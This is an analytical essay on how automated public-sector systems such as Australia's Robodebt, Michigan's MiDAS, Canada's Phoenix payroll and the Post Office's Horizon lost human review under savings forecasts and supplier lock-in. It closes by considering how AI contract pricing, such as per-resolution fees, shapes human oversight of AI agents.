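The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy and law, had stronger doubts. Its policy advisers concluded on 7 November that averaging was inconsistent with the legislation, and one of its lawyers reached a similar but more cautious view in December. Two of its officials later testified that they had found the proposal laughable, or so bad that they wanted to swear, but they did not tell their counterparts at the time. The department did not send detailed written objections until 20 January 2015.

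By then, officials had estimated in a draft brief of 15 January that the proposal would produce gross savings of A$1.2 billion, more than enough to cover the cost of every other option in the brief. Scott Morrison, the new social services minister, had asked for ways to protect the integrity of welfare spending. On 20 February he agreed that officials should develop the proposal and the policy and legal changes it needed.

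The proposal changed on its way to cabinet. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reprints the overview of the report by the royal commission, a powerful form of public inquiry, that later investigated the scheme. By 3 March 2015, the cabinet proposal no longer mentioned legal risk. It did not mention averaging, said that the scheme needed no new legislation, and falsely stated that the way officials assessed income would not change. The Expenditure Review Committee, a cabinet committee that approves spending, accepted it on 25 March. The May budget then counted on A$1.7 billion over five years from a package of welfare measures, most of it from Robodebt.

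The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which published its conclusions in March 2026. The anti-corruption commission found that Withnell had engaged in serious corrupt conduct in 2015 by intentionally misleading Department of Social Services officials while the cabinet submission was being prepared. It also found serious corrupt conduct by Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at that department, who intentionally misled the Ombudsman during a 2017 investigation of the scheme. It cleared the other four of corrupt conduct, including Morrison and Kathryn Campbell, who headed the Department of Human Services. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because it lacked enough admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt.

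### Why the forecast needed automation

The department could not have met its forecast with its existing staff. Before Robodebt, officers reviewed about 20,000 cases a year, so reviewing 866,857 cases would have taken them about 43 years. The cabinet proposal put the gross savings from these cases at A$1.1 billion, or about A$1,270 each. At that average, 100,000 manual reviews over five years would have saved about A$127 million, or 12% of the forecast. Officers chose the cases with the largest discrepancies, so they would have saved more than that, but probably not enough to reach the forecast. The department could have hired more officers, but their wages would have reduced the savings.

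The forecast was also too optimistic because it assumed that the hundreds of thousands of cases officers had not reviewed would yield similar sums to those they had. The Royal Commission pointed out that a discrepancy does not prove an overpayment, and that the 20,000 cases already reviewed each year had probably yielded most of the money.

To reach the forecast, the department made recipients do the checking its officers had done. The letters asked people to go online and explain discrepancies up to five years old, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Staff left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. The Royal Commission considered this lack of contact vital to the expected savings.

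Recipients could correct the figures before the system raised a debt, but a chance to object is a poor substitute for human review if most people don't know they have something to object to. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact. Many letters went to old addresses or to online accounts that people no longer checked. Other people logged on and confirmed that the annual total was right, without any warning that the system would spread it across the year and charge them.

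The department nevertheless launched the online system fully in September 2016, before anyone had properly evaluated the pilots or tested the screens with users. The last stage of the trial had involved around 1,000 people, but the department was soon sending 20,000 letters a week, equal to the number of cases it used to review in a year. By 27 January 2017 it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

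### Warnings and the end of the scheme

The warnings continued for almost three more years, and the Royal Commission describes how officials responded to each.

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| December 2016 to January 2017 | Newspapers reported false debts, and the Australian Council of Social Service explained the fault in averaging to the minister | Ministers defended the scheme and attacked its critics |
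| Early 2017 | The Ombudsman asked whether averaging was lawful | Officials gave a false account of earlier legal advice |
| By mid-2018 | Members of an appeals tribunal set aside debts based on averaging | The Department of Human Services corrected those cases but kept averaging |
| August 2018 | The law firm Clayton Utz said in draft advice that averaging was not permissible | The Department of Social Services left the advice in draft |
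| March 2019 | Government lawyers found no legal basis for a debt that a recipient had challenged in court | The Department of Human Services recalculated the debt in the hope of ending the case, and sought more advice |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advised that averaged income alone could not prove a debt | The government stopped relying on it alone on 19 November |

The National Anti-Corruption Commission adds that the Department of Human Services paused the online system in January 2017 to improve it. The pause was a good opportunity to bring back the old checks, but the department did not take it. In April, the Ombudsman reported that the debts the system raised were accurate based on the available information, and ministers cited the report as proof that the scheme was sound.

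In 2020 the Australian government announced that it would refund A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancel A$1.751 billion in debts under the Robodebt scheme. The Royal Commission estimated that the government spent A$971 million on running, suspending and winding back the scheme, according to the Department of Social Services transcript *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*. The net cost after estimated savings was A$565 million, which implies savings of only about A$406 million. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme refers to the "unreality" of the projected savings.

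### Did booked savings remove the reviewers?

The savings forecast clearly depended on removing human review, but that does not prove that booking the savings caused the removal. Staff had sketched the scheme's main features by March 2014, about eight months before Withnell's estimate and a year before the cabinet committee's approval. The original design therefore looks more like ordinary cost-cutting by a department with a backlog.

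Booking the savings could still have made the design harder to change. A department that only wants to save money can shrink or delay a scheme if a pilot goes badly. If the budget already includes A$1.7 billion in savings, either change leaves a shortfall that someone has to explain. This would explain the rushed launch in 2016. It also fits the government's decision to extend the scheme to more years of income in two mid-year budget updates, the first in 2015, before the online system existed. But an eager department might have rushed even without a forecast, and only evidence that officials rejected a slower version because of the budget would settle the question.

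The forecast explains less about what happened after early 2017. The online system worked so badly that the department had to bring in many temporary staff to handle enquiries, and it became clear that the scheme would never reach its promised savings. If officials had cared only about those savings, this should have made them more willing to stop. But stopping would also be expensive, because once the government admitted that averaging could not prove a debt, it would have to repay the people it had charged. That liability was a future cost, so weighing it was not a sunk-cost error. It was still a bad reason to continue, because every new false debt added to what the government would have to repay.

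The scheme probably could not have started in the form it did without concealment. The legislation needed to make averaging lawful would have changed people's past entitlements, and the Royal Commission thought parliament and the public would certainly have opposed it. If the cabinet paper had disclosed the legal problem, ministers might have insisted on that legislation or dropped the measure. The savings may have given officials a reason to conceal the problem, in which case the savings and the concealment are parts of the same explanation. However, the finding that Withnell misled other officials does not establish his motive.

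Wilson's conduct is hard to explain with theories that attribute escalation to self-justification. In Staw's experiment, students put more money into a failing division if they had chosen it themselves. Wilson had not chosen averaging, and in January 2015 she told colleagues she was concerned about it. Two years later she misled the Ombudsman about the scheme, perhaps to protect her department or to cover up her own failure to stop the proposal.

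Indifference to the people harmed also explains much of the failure. The department used behavioural research to steer recipients online but consulted no outside welfare groups about how the scheme might affect recipients. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commision Overview of Final Report* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, quotes the Commissioner's dismay at how little thought anyone gave to recipients, the neglect of legality, the rush, and "the lengths to which public servants were prepared to go to oblige ministers" who wanted savings. If the department had counted recipients' losses as its own, it would have seen 866,857 unreviewed cases as an enormous risk.

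Robodebt therefore supports a modest version of the claim about booked savings. The scheme was designed to cut costs, it got past cabinet through concealment, and the savings forecast probably made it harder to slow down. There is little evidence that money already spent on the system was an important cause.

### Michigan's fraud accusations

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency also averaged people's income. In May 2017 it was partway through reviewing about 28,000 fraud findings in which staff had played some part. According to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), the agency had overturned 6,872 of the 14,454 cases reviewed, or 47.5%. In 72% of those reversals, it had spread a person's wages evenly over a three-month quarter and concluded that they had worked in weeks when they claimed benefits. The US Department of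 Labor later disallowed this practice.

About a third of the accusations reviewed in this group therefore rested on averaging and did not hold up, even though a person had been involved. Human review does little good if reviewers have to apply the same faulty rule as the computer. Similarly, bringing people back into Robodebt would have helped only if they could ask for payslips and refuse to raise a debt when there were none.

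MiDAS had other faults when it worked alone. It decided both whether people qualified for benefits and whether they had committed fraud, as FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) explains. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* reprints a newspaper investigation that found some records had not transferred properly from the agency's 30-year-old mainframe. MiDAS still used the transferred records to judge claims dating back to 2007. It also could not read some forms that claimants had faxed. It accused one man of fraud even though he had told the agency that he had quit his job. At his hearing, an agency representative conceded that he had not committed fraud.

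Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases as fraud, and that the well-known 93% error rate came from a review of only some of them. Since the agency acknowledged about 20,000 false accusations, the review must have covered roughly 21,500 cases, or 40% of the total. The state later reported an error rate of 85% for a larger group of 40,195 accusations. Both rates cover only people MiDAS accused, so they don't measure how often it was wrong about claimants in general. They also count cases as errors when people had been overpaid but had not intended fraud.

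Planned savings may explain why Michigan lost its reviewers, since the layoffs came a year before MiDAS began. But unemployment in Michigan was falling as the state recovered from the recession, and a smaller caseload could have led to layoffs anyway. The agency also found reviewers when it came under enough pressure. After August 2015, trained staff made all fraud determinations, and within two years the agency had re-examined more than 62,000 earlier ones. This suggests that human review was still possible after the layoffs, though they had made it expensive or inconvenient.

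The agency could have acted much sooner, since administrative judges were blaming MiDAS for false accusations by April 2014, 16 months before the agency stopped them. CSG Government Solutions, a contractor that reported on the project, mostly praised the system's efficiency. But it also warned in May 2014 that staff often lacked the original documents for cases from the old system, and in September that such cases made up 33% of the agency's workload. The agency had cut its staff and was collecting far more in fines, and both gave it a reason to leave fraud decisions to the computer. It is impossible to tell from the judges' rulings or the contractor's reports how much each reason mattered.

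The vendor contracts do not seem to have forced the agency to do without reviewers, since it brought them back while still using MiDAS. When the state decided to replace MiDAS, it awarded Deloitte a $78 million contract, according to Bridge Michigan. The high cost of replacing the software may help explain why the agency kept it for so long.

By August 2017 the Michigan Talent Investment Agency was refunding more than $20.8 million to people it had wrongly penalised. A state appeals court dismissed their claim for further damages, but in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that claimants could seek damages for the violation of their right to due process. The state agreed to a $20 million settlement that autumn. These costs came too late to affect the decision to remove reviewers in 2013, when the people falsely accused bore most of the risk.

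### Canada's lost pay advisers

Canada's Phoenix payroll system, which served 290,000 federal employees, shows how early staff cuts can make a delay seem impossible. It is not a clear case of premature autonomy, because staff still entered many of the changes to people's pay. But the government expected it to replace much of the work of pay advisers, the specialists who processed pay and corrected errors.

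The Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018) explains where the forecast savings of C$70 million a year were to come from. The government eliminated about 1,200 pay adviser positions across its departments and created 550 jobs at a new centre in Miramichi, New Brunswick, 460 of them for pay advisers. Advisers had handled an average of 184 employees' files each, which the government expected to rise to 200 at the new centre and then to 400 with Phoenix.

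In July 2015 the department in charge, Public Services and Procurement Canada, learned that each adviser at Miramichi could handle only about 150 files. Many experienced advisers had not moved there, and their replacements were still learning. At that rate, the centre would have needed more than 1,200 advisers, nearly three times as many as it had, for the 184,000 employees it was due to serve. The executives running the project did not hire more advisers or revise the forecast. They still expected productivity to more than double once Phoenix arrived.

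The software also had problems. IBM, the main contractor, had said in 2012 that it would cost C$274 million, but the approved budget was C$155 million. The executives removed or postponed more than 100 functions, such as the processing of back pay, and assigned fewer people to the project rather than ask for more money. In June 2015 they cancelled a pilot because of serious defects, and they did not reschedule it because that would have delayed the launch. The Auditor General examined 111 of the functions planned for the launch and found that 30 were missing. Of the other 81, a fifth had failed their tests, and the department had not retested them.

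On 29 January 2016, less than a month before the launch, department officials warned senior officials from across the government that delaying Phoenix would leave the government without the money and pay advisers to keep the old system running. The warning concerned future costs, so it did not depend on the sunk-cost fallacy, and a manager with no attachment to the project would have faced the same problem. But the shortage existed partly because the government had already cut the advisers, expecting the new system to work.

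The government may have had more choice than the briefing implied. The 55 departments and agencies that did not use the Miramichi centre still had about 800 pay advisers of their own. Gartner, a consulting company, recommended starting with a few departments that had simpler pay arrangements and running the old and new systems side by side. The project's executives did not consider this advice before the launch. They told the head of their department that everything was ready and left out the serious problems they knew about.

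Phoenix went live in two waves, in February and April 2016. By June 2017 the government had over C$520 million in outstanding pay errors, counting both overpayments and underpayments. Postponing the savings for a year would have cost it about C$70 million, plus the cost of running the old system longer. The delay would probably still have been worth the money, since the failure cost the government hundreds of millions of dollars and left tens of thousands of employees with pay problems.

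It is less clear why the executives went ahead. In a message accompanying the audit, the Auditor General of Canada (2018) wrote that the audit showed how the failure happened but could not explain why. Goss Gilroy Inc.'s *Lessons Learned from the Transformation of Pay Administration Initiative*, an independent study the government commissioned, mainly attributes the failure to people underestimating the project's complexity. It also notes that the old system was failing and that turnover among pay advisers was high, so the fallback was weakening even without the cuts. The Canadian Payroll Reporter quotes a report's view that the cuts "may have been motivated by urgency in achieving planned initiative savings", combined with too much confidence in the software. The effects of optimism and booked savings are hard to separate here because optimism also produced the forecast.

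The Government of Canada's *Integrated strategy for human resources and pay* now lists reducing capacity too early among the mistakes of the Phoenix project. The government is working on another overhaul of its human resources and pay systems and says it is applying the lessons of Phoenix. Goss Gilroy advised expecting no savings until well after launch and keeping enough skilled staff until the new arrangements are fully in place.

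### What carries over to AI?

Robodebt did simple arithmetic on tax records, MiDAS matched records and applied the agency's rules, Phoenix was customised payroll software, and Horizon was the British Post Office's faulty accounting software. None of them was a modern AI model. A modern model might have avoided some of their errors. It could probably have read the faxed forms that MiDAS missed, or helped a recipient find the right payslip. But no model can work out someone's fortnightly pay from an annual total alone, because many patterns of work produce the same total.

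A fixed rule is also easier to test than an AI agent. If averaging produced a false debt in a quarter of cases, checking 20 random cases against payslips would have had a 99.7% chance of exposing at least one. An AI agent may handle two similar cases differently, and an update can change its behaviour, so an organisation would need larger samples and repeated checks before booking savings from removing reviewers.

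A company might forecast that each employee can oversee twice as many cases once an AI agent does most of the work, and cut half the team in advance. If the forecast is wrong, the remaining staff will have to approve decisions they have not properly checked, or let the agent act alone. Some companies that cut customer service staff for AI have since reversed the decision. Reversing cuts is harder when the work takes years to learn, as Canada found when it moved its pay work to Miramichi and its experienced advisers did not follow. A company can avoid much of this risk by waiting to cut staff until it has measured how many cases each person can oversee.

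Finance departments can also question savings forecasts more closely before accepting them. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that officials document the assumptions and data behind savings from welfare compliance measures and give them to the finance department to test. The Expenditure Review Committee approved Robodebt in March 2015, before the pilots began. If the finance department had waited for the pilot results, it could have asked what would happen to the 60% of people who never got in touch.

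## Can a contract keep a buyer relying on a system known to be faulty?

A contract can give a buyer good reasons to keep a faulty system, because leaving may cost more than tolerating the faults, but it doesn't give the buyer a reason to believe the system's output. The British Post Office kept renewing its contract for Horizon, the accounting software its branches began using in 1999, and used Horizon's figures to prosecute the people who ran those branches. Switching costs largely explain the renewals but explain very little about the prosecutions, which owe more to the law on computer evidence, the Post Office's power to make branch managers pay for shortfalls and, probably, its later wish to protect itself.

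### How buyers become locked in

*Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006) traces switching costs to investments that a buyer would have to repeat for a new supplier, such as buying equipment and learning to use a product. *Markets with Consumer Switching Costs* (Klemperer, 1987) also describes "artificial" costs that suppliers create, for instance through discounts for repeat purchases.

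In Farrell and Klemperer's simplest model, a buyer needs a product in two periods and suppliers can't commit to a later price. Suppose the product costs £10 million per period to supply and switching costs £4 million. In the second period a rival would offer £10 million, so the current supplier can charge almost £14 million without losing the buyer. Suppliers anticipate this and compete for the buyer by cutting the first price to £6 million. The buyer pays £20 million in total, just as it would without switching costs. Farrell and Klemperer call this pattern "bargains followed by ripoffs", and they think switching costs are more likely to raise prices than lower them in real markets. A supplier could also exploit the £4 million switching cost by letting quality slip.

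Some evidence suggests that public bodies get locked in this way. Farrell and Klemperer cite a 1993 study by Greenstein of US federal agencies buying mainframe computers in the 1970s. Agencies tended to buy from a supplier they already used, even after Greenstein accounted for other reasons that supplier might suit them.

The economist Oliver Williamson put more weight on bargaining after the contract begins. Software built around one buyer's procedures is worth little to anyone else, so the buyer and the supplier come to depend on each other. No complex contract can cover everything, and when something unexpected happens, either party can use the other's dependence to demand better terms, which economists call hold-up. Williamson (2009) argues in *Transaction Cost Economics* that the risk of costly failures to adapt grows with this dependence, and that at some point a firm does better to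 do the work itself.

### When is it sensible to stay?

A buyer should stay with its supplier while the future gain from leaving is smaller than the switching cost. Suppose errors in a system cost a buyer £3 million a year. A rival system costs the same to run and makes no errors, but moving to it would cost £15 million.

| Situation | Buyer's gain from leaving, per year | Years considered | Total gain | Best choice for the buyer |
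|---|---|---|---|---|
| No human review | £3m | 4 | £12m | Stay |
| Reviewers cost £1m a year and prevent £2m of losses | £2m | 4 | £8m | Stay |
| No human review, and branch managers pay £2.5m of the losses | £0.5m | 4 | £2m | Stay |
| No human review, longer horizon | £3m | 10 | £30m | Leave |

In the second row, the buyer saves £1 million a year by hiring the reviewers, even though it stays in the contract. If anything, a buyer that can't leave has more reason to invest in human review, because the system's errors will affect it for longer.

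That reason disappears if the buyer can pass its losses on, as the company with the refund agent can. When branch managers pay £2.5 million of the £3 million in losses, the reviewers save the buyer only about £0.33 million a year, a third of what they cost. The buyer will therefore keep the faulty system and leave its errors unchecked.

A buyer can also stay too long by looking only one year ahead. If switching would cost £15 million once and gain the buyer £3 million a year, a buyer that compares those two figures at each annual renewal will renew every time, although leaving would make it £15 million better off over ten years.

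### The faults the Post Office accepted

Most British post offices are run by sub-postmasters, self-employed people contracted to operate a branch. According to The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides*, about 1,000 of them were wrongly prosecuted and convicted between 1999 and 2015 because of Horizon. The public inquiry has published only the first of its final report's six volumes, which covers the human cost and compensation. In July 2026 its chair wrote that the others were "some months" from completion (Williams, 2026, *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*). The fullest accounts of how Horizon began are therefore the arguments the parties put to the inquiry in 2022, and each party had an interest in blaming the others.

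In May 1996 the Post Office and the Department of Social Security signed a contract with ICL Pathway, a subsidiary of the computer company ICL, later part of Fujitsu. ICL Pathway was to computerise the branches and provide a card for collecting welfare benefits. Under this private finance deal, the supplier paid to build the system and would earn the money back once it was in use. The Post Office told the inquiry that the supplier used the deal to refuse requests for design documents. Post Office staff saw outline designs, but not the code or the number of bugs testers had found.

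The supplier knew that the part of Horizon that recorded sales and produced branch accounts was faulty. In August 1998 it set up a task force because staff were finding faults faster than they could clear them. The task force reported that the code was bad, and one of the report's two authors wanted to rewrite it. *Phase 2 Closing Submissions made on behalf of CPs*, submitted to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry by lawyers for five people whom the Post Office had prosecuted or sued, describes how the supplier's managers decided against a rewrite. One of the managers wrote that they had accepted "the ongoing cost of maintenance rather than the cost of a rewrite". This compares two future costs, so it isn't a sunk-cost error, but it leaves out what the remaining faults would cost sub-postmasters.

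The Post Office says it never saw the task force's report. Jeremy Folkes, who helped check the system for the Post Office, testified that the report would have tipped the balance towards abandoning the project. Post Office managers did have other warnings. In December 1998 a team of outside reviewers told them of a serious problem with how the supplier had developed the system. Early in 1999 Folkes and his colleague John Meagher voted to end the project.

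In May 1999 the government dropped the benefits card and the Department of Social Security left the project. The Post Office signed a new agreement in July, which made it easier for Horizon to pass its acceptance tests. Under the old contract, the Post Office could eventually leave if one high-severity fault or ten medium-severity faults remained. The new agreement still ruled out high-severity faults but allowed up to 20 medium-severity ones, with no more than ten under any one specification, if the parties agreed a timetable for fixing them. This gave the supplier a strong incentive to argue that no fault was high-severity.

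The Post Office and its supplier disagreed about the severity of a fault called Acceptance Incident 376. Post Office staff found in July 1999 that some branch accounts did not balance. The supplier acknowledged in a document that a sub-postmaster might have to make good an error caused "by system failure rather than human failure". The Post Office rated the fault as high severity. The supplier rated it medium, then low in another version of the document dated two days later. Its commercial director conceded at the inquiry that only a high rating was defensible. At the time, according to Computer Weekly, a live trial in 300 branches was causing "difficulties and trauma" for sub-postmasters trying to balance their accounts.

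Horizon failed to win acceptance in August because of Incident 376 and two other disputed faults. The supplier then had three months to fix them, and the Post Office could have ended the contract if Horizon failed again. Instead the two sides held seven workshops, and on 24 September the Post Office accepted Horizon with none of the three faults fully resolved. It kept the right to postpone the rollout if more than 0.6% of branch accounts had discrepancies over six weeks. It suspended the rollout in November, partly because of Incident 376, and resumed it in January 2000 after the measured rate fell to 0.06% and the supplier added a check for mismatched data.

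### Why did the project go ahead?

The contract gave the Post Office a way out of accepting Horizon, though a slow one. Much of the pressure to accept it came from the government. John Roberts, the Post Office's chief executive, testified that the board received the 1999 deal "at the end of a gun". When a Post Office representative said they needed to establish exactly what they were buying, the minister Ian McCartney refused to let the 2001 deadline slip.

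In their submissions to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, the lawyers blame the sunk-cost fallacy for the government's decision. They rely partly on Geoff Mulgan, an adviser to the prime minister who had warned against proceeding with a possibly unreliable system. Mulgan told the inquiry that people who have put a lot of time into something try hard to keep it alive, even when they should cut their losses. His evidence is valuable because he was there, but he was explaining other people's motives more than 20 years later.

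The same submissions also list reasons for continuing that are unrelated to past spending. Ministers feared a damaging lawsuit from ICL, the collapse of a famous British company, post office closures and a loss of Japanese investment. These possible future harms might have been enough to save the project even if nobody had cared about the years already spent on it. Since the supplier had financed the development, the government probably had more time and reputation at stake than money.

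The supplier depended on the deal too, as Williamson's theory would predict. ICL planned to sell shares to the public, and the lawyers argue that the Horizon contract was important to those plans. Reaching rollout milestones in 1999 also released payments of £69 million and £90 million. Both sides therefore had a lot to gain from agreeing that the faults were manageable. If the two sides were wrong, the losses would fall on sub-postmasters, who had no say in the agreement.

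### Twenty-seven years with the same supplier

Lock-in is a better explanation of why the Post Office kept Horizon after the rollout. It hired IBM to build a replacement but abandoned that project in 2016. It later tried to develop its own system, New Branch IT, and gave that up too. These failures show that the difficulty and risk of switching were real.

The Post Office also kept extending its Fujitsu contract. Post Office's *IT services* (2021), an official procurement notice, extended it from March 2023 to March 2024, with an option for another year, at a cost of up to £42.5 million. The stated purpose was to prepare for leaving Fujitsu. By the time of the annual report that the Post Office (2025) quoted in a freedom of information response, the contract ran to March 2026. Post Office's *1 Year Extension of the Horizon Services Agreement* (2025) then added another year for £41 million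 and warned that a further six to twelve months might be necessary. By then, the contract's value had risen from about £847 million to £2.48 billion, a figure that includes inflation.

Both notices give similar reasons for staying. Horizon is an old, complicated system that combines banking, government services, mail and retail, and a new supplier might not receive all of Fujitsu's know-how. The Post Office would also have to pay for two systems or suppliers during the change. These extra expenses are switching costs, though the notices call them "sunk costs".

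However, the Post Office had a reason to stress the difficulties in these notices, because it was relying on a rule that lets public bodies extend a contract without a new competition when changing supplier is impractical. It had also made the time pressure worse by starting to look for a company to take over Horizon only in the summer of 2025, less than a year before the contract was due to expire. It then said that no other company could be ready in time. In this, the Post Office resembles the buyer in the example who only ever looks one year ahead.

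Post Office's *Horizon Replacement Programme* announced 2026 contract awards to Accenture and OneView Commerce, with Fujitsu continuing to support Horizon until Fujitsu's exit. Computer Weekly's *Post Office delays signing Horizon replacement for third time* (2026) had reported another postponement at the end of June. According to Post Office's *All suppliers now in place for Horizon replacement programme*, Accenture will take over the daily running of Horizon while the new branch software arrives in phases. The Post Office will therefore probably still be using Horizon after Fujitsu leaves, and it could have been locked in to the software even with a supplier it trusted completely.

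### Why did the Post Office treat Horizon's figures as proof?

Keeping Horizon didn't require the Post Office to prosecute anyone, so it could have avoided much of the harm without changing supplier. It could have used the software to run its branches and still demanded other evidence, such as missing cash traced to a particular person, before accusing a sub-postmaster of theft. *Post Office scandal* (Lloyd, 2026) reports that compensation had passed £1.7 billion by October 2026. That is about twice the original value of the Horizon contract.

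The supplier's contract did make prosecutions easier, because the July 1999 agreement required ICL Pathway to provide audit trails and other information for investigations and prosecutions. But that requirement didn't guarantee that the records were right. The Post Office should also have been more cautious because the supplier's secrecy kept it from inspecting the code that produced the figures.

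The Post Office's contracts with sub-postmasters probably mattered more. They let the Post Office claim shortfalls from sub-postmasters, so an error in Horizon could look like a debt that someone else had to pay. This weakened the financial reason to check Horizon's output, as in the third row of the table. According to the lawyers' submissions, sub-postmasters also had no way to challenge the data within Horizon. Post Office staff still decided whom to prosecute, but that offered little protection if they accepted the computer's figure without looking for another explanation.

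The acceptance targets also suited company accounts much better than criminal trials. Stuart Sweetman, a senior Post Office manager, testified that the 1999 agreements had reduced errors enough for the company's overall accounts to be "true and fair", but had not solved the problem for individual branches. Each of the Post Office's roughly 18,000 branches produced a weekly account. The 0.6% target would have allowed about 108 accounts with discrepancies a week. Even the measured rate of 0.06% would mean about 11 a week, or 560 a year.

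A system can be reliable enough for bookkeeping and still be poor evidence against an individual, because a prosecutor needs to know what share of the apparent shortfalls comes from faults. Suppose faults in Horizon caused 11 shortfalls a week and theft or human error caused another 11. Horizon would then have caused half of all the shortfalls, even though 99.94% of accounts were free of such faults. These numbers are only illustrative, because not every discrepancy would create a shortfall, and the Post Office's measurements may have missed other kinds of error.

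### The presumption that computers work

A change in the law made this problem easier to ignore. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required prosecutors in England and Wales to show that a computer was working properly before they could use its records as evidence. In July 1999 a Post Office review noted that staff still needed to demonstrate that Horizon met the Act's requirements. Parliament repealed section 69 that year on the advice of the Law Commission, and the repeal took effect in April 2000, less than three months after the Horizon rollout resumed.

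Courts then relied on an older common-law presumption that a machine is working properly unless there is evidence that it isn't. A defendant who produces such evidence can make the prosecution prove that the computer was reliable. The presumption works reasonably well for devices that fail in obvious ways but badly for software with hidden faults, particularly when the prosecutor and its supplier hold the fault records. A sub-postmaster might know that the figures were wrong but be unable to show why. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change the presumption.

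The presumption helps explain why courts accepted Horizon's figures, but it did not require the Post Office to rely on them. Prosecutors were still free to investigate, and the Post Office knew about Incident 376. Convictions rose from six in 2000 to 41 in 2001 and then ran at about 50 to 70 a year, according to a timeline by the journalist Nick Wallis that the lawyers cite. The change in the law may have contributed to that increase, but Horizon was also reaching thousands more branches at the same time, and the figures don't show how much of the increase was due to each.

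### Ignorance or self-protection?

The Post Office has blamed poor communication for part of the failure. At a hearing of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2024), the Post Office's lawyer said that senior executives and board members apparently did not know that it conducted its own prosecutions. The lawyer also said that when the Post Office separated from Royal Mail in 2012, nobody made sure that incoming leaders knew about the prosecutions or how heavily those cases depended on Horizon. If this is true, some leaders defended the system without knowing that it was being used to prosecute people.

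The lawyers for the five victims do not accept ignorance as an excuse for the earlier board. They argue that its members must have known about the investigations department and the power to recover shortfalls, and avoided the subject because it threatened their plans to automate. The board badly needed new income after losing the benefits card, and the lawyers describe automation as an article of faith. That would explain why nobody wanted to hear about faults in 1999, but it is an inference from the board's silence.

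The Post Office can't have brought the first prosecutions to protect earlier convictions, because there were no Horizon convictions yet. That motive becomes more plausible as the number of cases grows. Admitting in 2010 that Horizon could create false shortfalls would have cast doubt on hundreds of convictions, exposed the Post Office to compensation claims and embarrassed the people who had brought the cases. As in Robodebt, these were future costs rather than sunk ones.

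The case of Lee Castleton suggests that the Post Office was also thinking about other sub-postmasters. His branch in Bridlington showed an unexplained loss of £26,000, and the Post Office sued him for the money in 2006. Computer Weekly's *KC names Post Office staff he believes conspired to pervert the course* reports his barrister's allegation that staff withheld evidence and set out to crush him as an example to others. The police investigation into the scandal is still under way. If the allegation is true, the Post Office was protecting its ability to collect shortfalls as well as its reputation.

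The government has also begun to investigate software that some branches used before Horizon. If the Post Office prosecuted people based on faulty figures from that software too, its contract with Fujitsu can't be why it began trusting computers over sub-postmasters.

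## Do today's AI contracts push buyers towards more autonomy?

Some AI contracts reward autonomy, especially those with a fee for each case an agent settles without a person. But the reward goes mainly to the seller, and a buyer that bears the losses from mistakes still has good reason to pass doubtful cases to its staff. Buyers also seem less tied to their AI suppliers than the Post Office was to Fujitsu. In the 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department, the department wanted to remove limits on autonomy that Anthropic, the supplier, wanted to keep.

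### How sellers charge for AI

Many companies commit to spending a set amount on AI over a year, or buy credits in advance. If they lose whatever they don't use, each extra task costs them nothing until the credits run out. Even a manager who ignores sunk costs would then run more work through the system. This needn't weaken human review, and the company could spend spare credits on a second agent that checks the first. But the money for human reviewers usually comes from a different budget, so the extra output may arrive without extra people to check it.

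With a per-seat licence, a company pays for each employee who can use the system. Microsoft, for example, charged $30 per user per month for its 365 Copilot assistant in 2025. A seller paid this way loses revenue if its agents replace the customer's staff, so it has some reason to keep people involved. But the buyer may see unused seats as waste and press staff to use them.

Other sellers start with a very low price. In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for US federal agencies, announced deals offering OpenAI's and Anthropic's assistants for $1. A buyer that has paid $1 has almost no sunk cost, but it may build its work around the product and then face a much higher price. Sweeney (2026), in *Why enterprise AI buyers must demand proof before signing*, warns that introductory prices can look generous for three years before renewal costs surprise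 buyers. This is the "bargains followed by ripoffs" pattern from the theory of switching costs. Sweeney is a consultant writing from experience, and she gives no figures on how often this pattern occurs with AI.

Sellers also add agents to software that customers already own. Without a new purchase to approve, the agent may not get the checks that a purchase would trigger, and the seller's default settings may determine how much authority it has. Sweeney advises buyers to keep control of permissions, oversight and audit trails, and to decide in advance who is accountable when an agent acts.

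### How a fee per resolved case changes the decision

Fees per resolved case link price to autonomy most directly. In 2025 Intercom, which sells customer-service software, charged 99 cents for each conversation its AI agent resolved. A conversation could count as resolved if the customer left without asking for more help.

Suppose a company's agent can either answer a customer or pass the case to an employee, who spends $5 worth of time on it and always gets it right. A wrong answer costs the company $40. The vendor charges $1 for each case the agent answers and nothing for the cases it passes on, and running the agent costs the vendor the same either way.

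| Chance the agent is wrong | Company's cost if the agent answers, flat licence | Company's cost if the agent answers, $1 fee | Vendor's income, $1 fee | Vendor's income, $1 fee less $8 per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $2.00 | $3.00 | $1.00 | $0.60 |
| 11% | $4.40 | $5.40 | $1.00 | $0.12 |
| 30% | $12.00 | $13.00 | $1.00 | −$1.40 |

Under a flat licence, the company should let the agent answer whenever its chance of being wrong is below 12.5%, because $40 × 12.5% = $5. With the $1 fee, the cut-off falls to 10%. The fee makes the company slightly more willing to use its staff, since passing a case to them saves the $1.

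The vendor earns its dollar even when the agent's answer is doubtful, so it would prefer the agent never to hand a case to a person. The outcome depends on who sets the level of doubt at which the agent hands a case over. If the vendor sets it and the company doesn't check, the agent may keep many cases that the company would rather give to a person.

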